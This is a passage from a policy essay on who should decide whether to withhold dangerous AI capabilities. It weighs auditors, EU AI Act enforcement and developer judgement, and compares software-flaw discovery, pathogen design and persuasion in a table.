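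Outside auditors have less at stake if the company doesn't choose and pay them. They can repeat the tests, look for a missed substitute and publish a disagreement. But they usually can't stop a release. The bird flu board could also only advise, and its independence didn't produce agreement. Auditors are most useful for questions with measurable answers, such as whether the safeguards work. They have no special authority to say how many deaths would justify keeping a useful tool from millions of people.

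What to restrict is a political question, and only governments can bind every developer in a country, including any that would ignore a common rule. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and, if it finds a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model on the European market. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

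This power applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, so it is a check on an optimistic developer, but only in the European market. The provider can still sell elsewhere, criminals outside Europe can still use the model, and a recall doesn't delete copies of open weights. A restriction could also leave European defenders without a tool that Americans have, as happened to European banks in April 2026. The Commission will do the most good if it acts before a provider publishes weights, when a restriction can still change what attackers have.

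Governments have their own interests in these decisions. An agency that breaks into foreign networks, for example, may want a hacking capability to stay secret for reasons unrelated to public safety. For most capabilities, it is probably enough for the developer to decide and for an outside party to check the tests, because a provider can correct a mistake. The case for a government veto is much stronger where one wrong release could be catastrophic and irreversible.

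### Three capabilities compared

The table applies the seven questions to three capabilities. Answers marked E rest mainly on evidence, and those marked J rest mainly on judgement.

| Question | Finding software flaws | Designing novel pathogens | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm, and can anyone reverse it? | Mostly costly and repairable so far (E); deaths if essential services fail (J) | Possibly millions of deaths, which nobody can reverse (J) | Small changes of opinion that mostly fade within months (E); worse if aimed at one key person (J) |
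| Who is newly able to do harm? | Many unskilled people, against weakly defended networks (E) | Few novices with the AI of mid-2025 (E); unknown for newer models and for experts (J) | Anyone who can find enough listeners (J) |
| What substitutes exist? | Open models four to seven months behind (E) | No good measurement; probably few (J) | Many ordinary chat models, and human persuaders (J) |
| How fast can defenders act? | A median of 43 days to finish patching, and often never (E) | Nearly a year for the first Covid vaccine (E) | Quickly for payments, slowly for public opinion (J) |
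| What beneficial use do people lose? | A great deal, since programmers need it for repairs (E) | Little for the public, more for some researchers (J) | A lot, because teaching and advice use the same skill (J) |
| Can the developer enforce a restriction? | Partly, on hosted models (E) | Fairly well, by filtering and vetting; tested only on small models (E) | Hardly, without making the model worse at conversation (J) |
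| What would end the restriction? | An equally good open model, or finished repairs (J) | Defences that work against unknown germs (J) | Evidence that limits on mass use aren't needed (J) |

The column for pathogens contains the most important guesses, but the case for withholding is clearest there. The possible harm is so large, and the public's loss so small, that the estimates could be far off without changing the decision. The decision would change if a free model were found to design such a pathogen equally well. Withholding another model would then protect hardly anyone, and the effort should go into screening DNA orders and better defences.

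The evidence is best for AI that works on software flaws, but whether to restrict it is least obvious because the benefits and dangers are both large. It helps to divide the capability, so that anyone can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own code, but only vetted users can use it to build working attacks until open models catch up. GPT-6 Cyber shows why building attacks needs care. CNA reports that OpenAI used the model to produce working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The company has sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Until the maintainers fix such flaws, a single company can attack a large share of the world's servers, and the danger from criminals continues.

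Persuasion is a poor candidate for withholding because a model that explains things clearly is also good at persuading people. A provider can instead restrict mass messaging, which limits the advantage AI gets from writing more and faster. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its capability thresholds, by restricting the use of its tools in political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating organised influence operations. Such rules can't bind people who run an open model, but if the model lacked the capability, they could easily replace it. This conclusion would change if an experiment showed that AI could persuade particular people, such as laboratory or power station staff, to do something dangerous.
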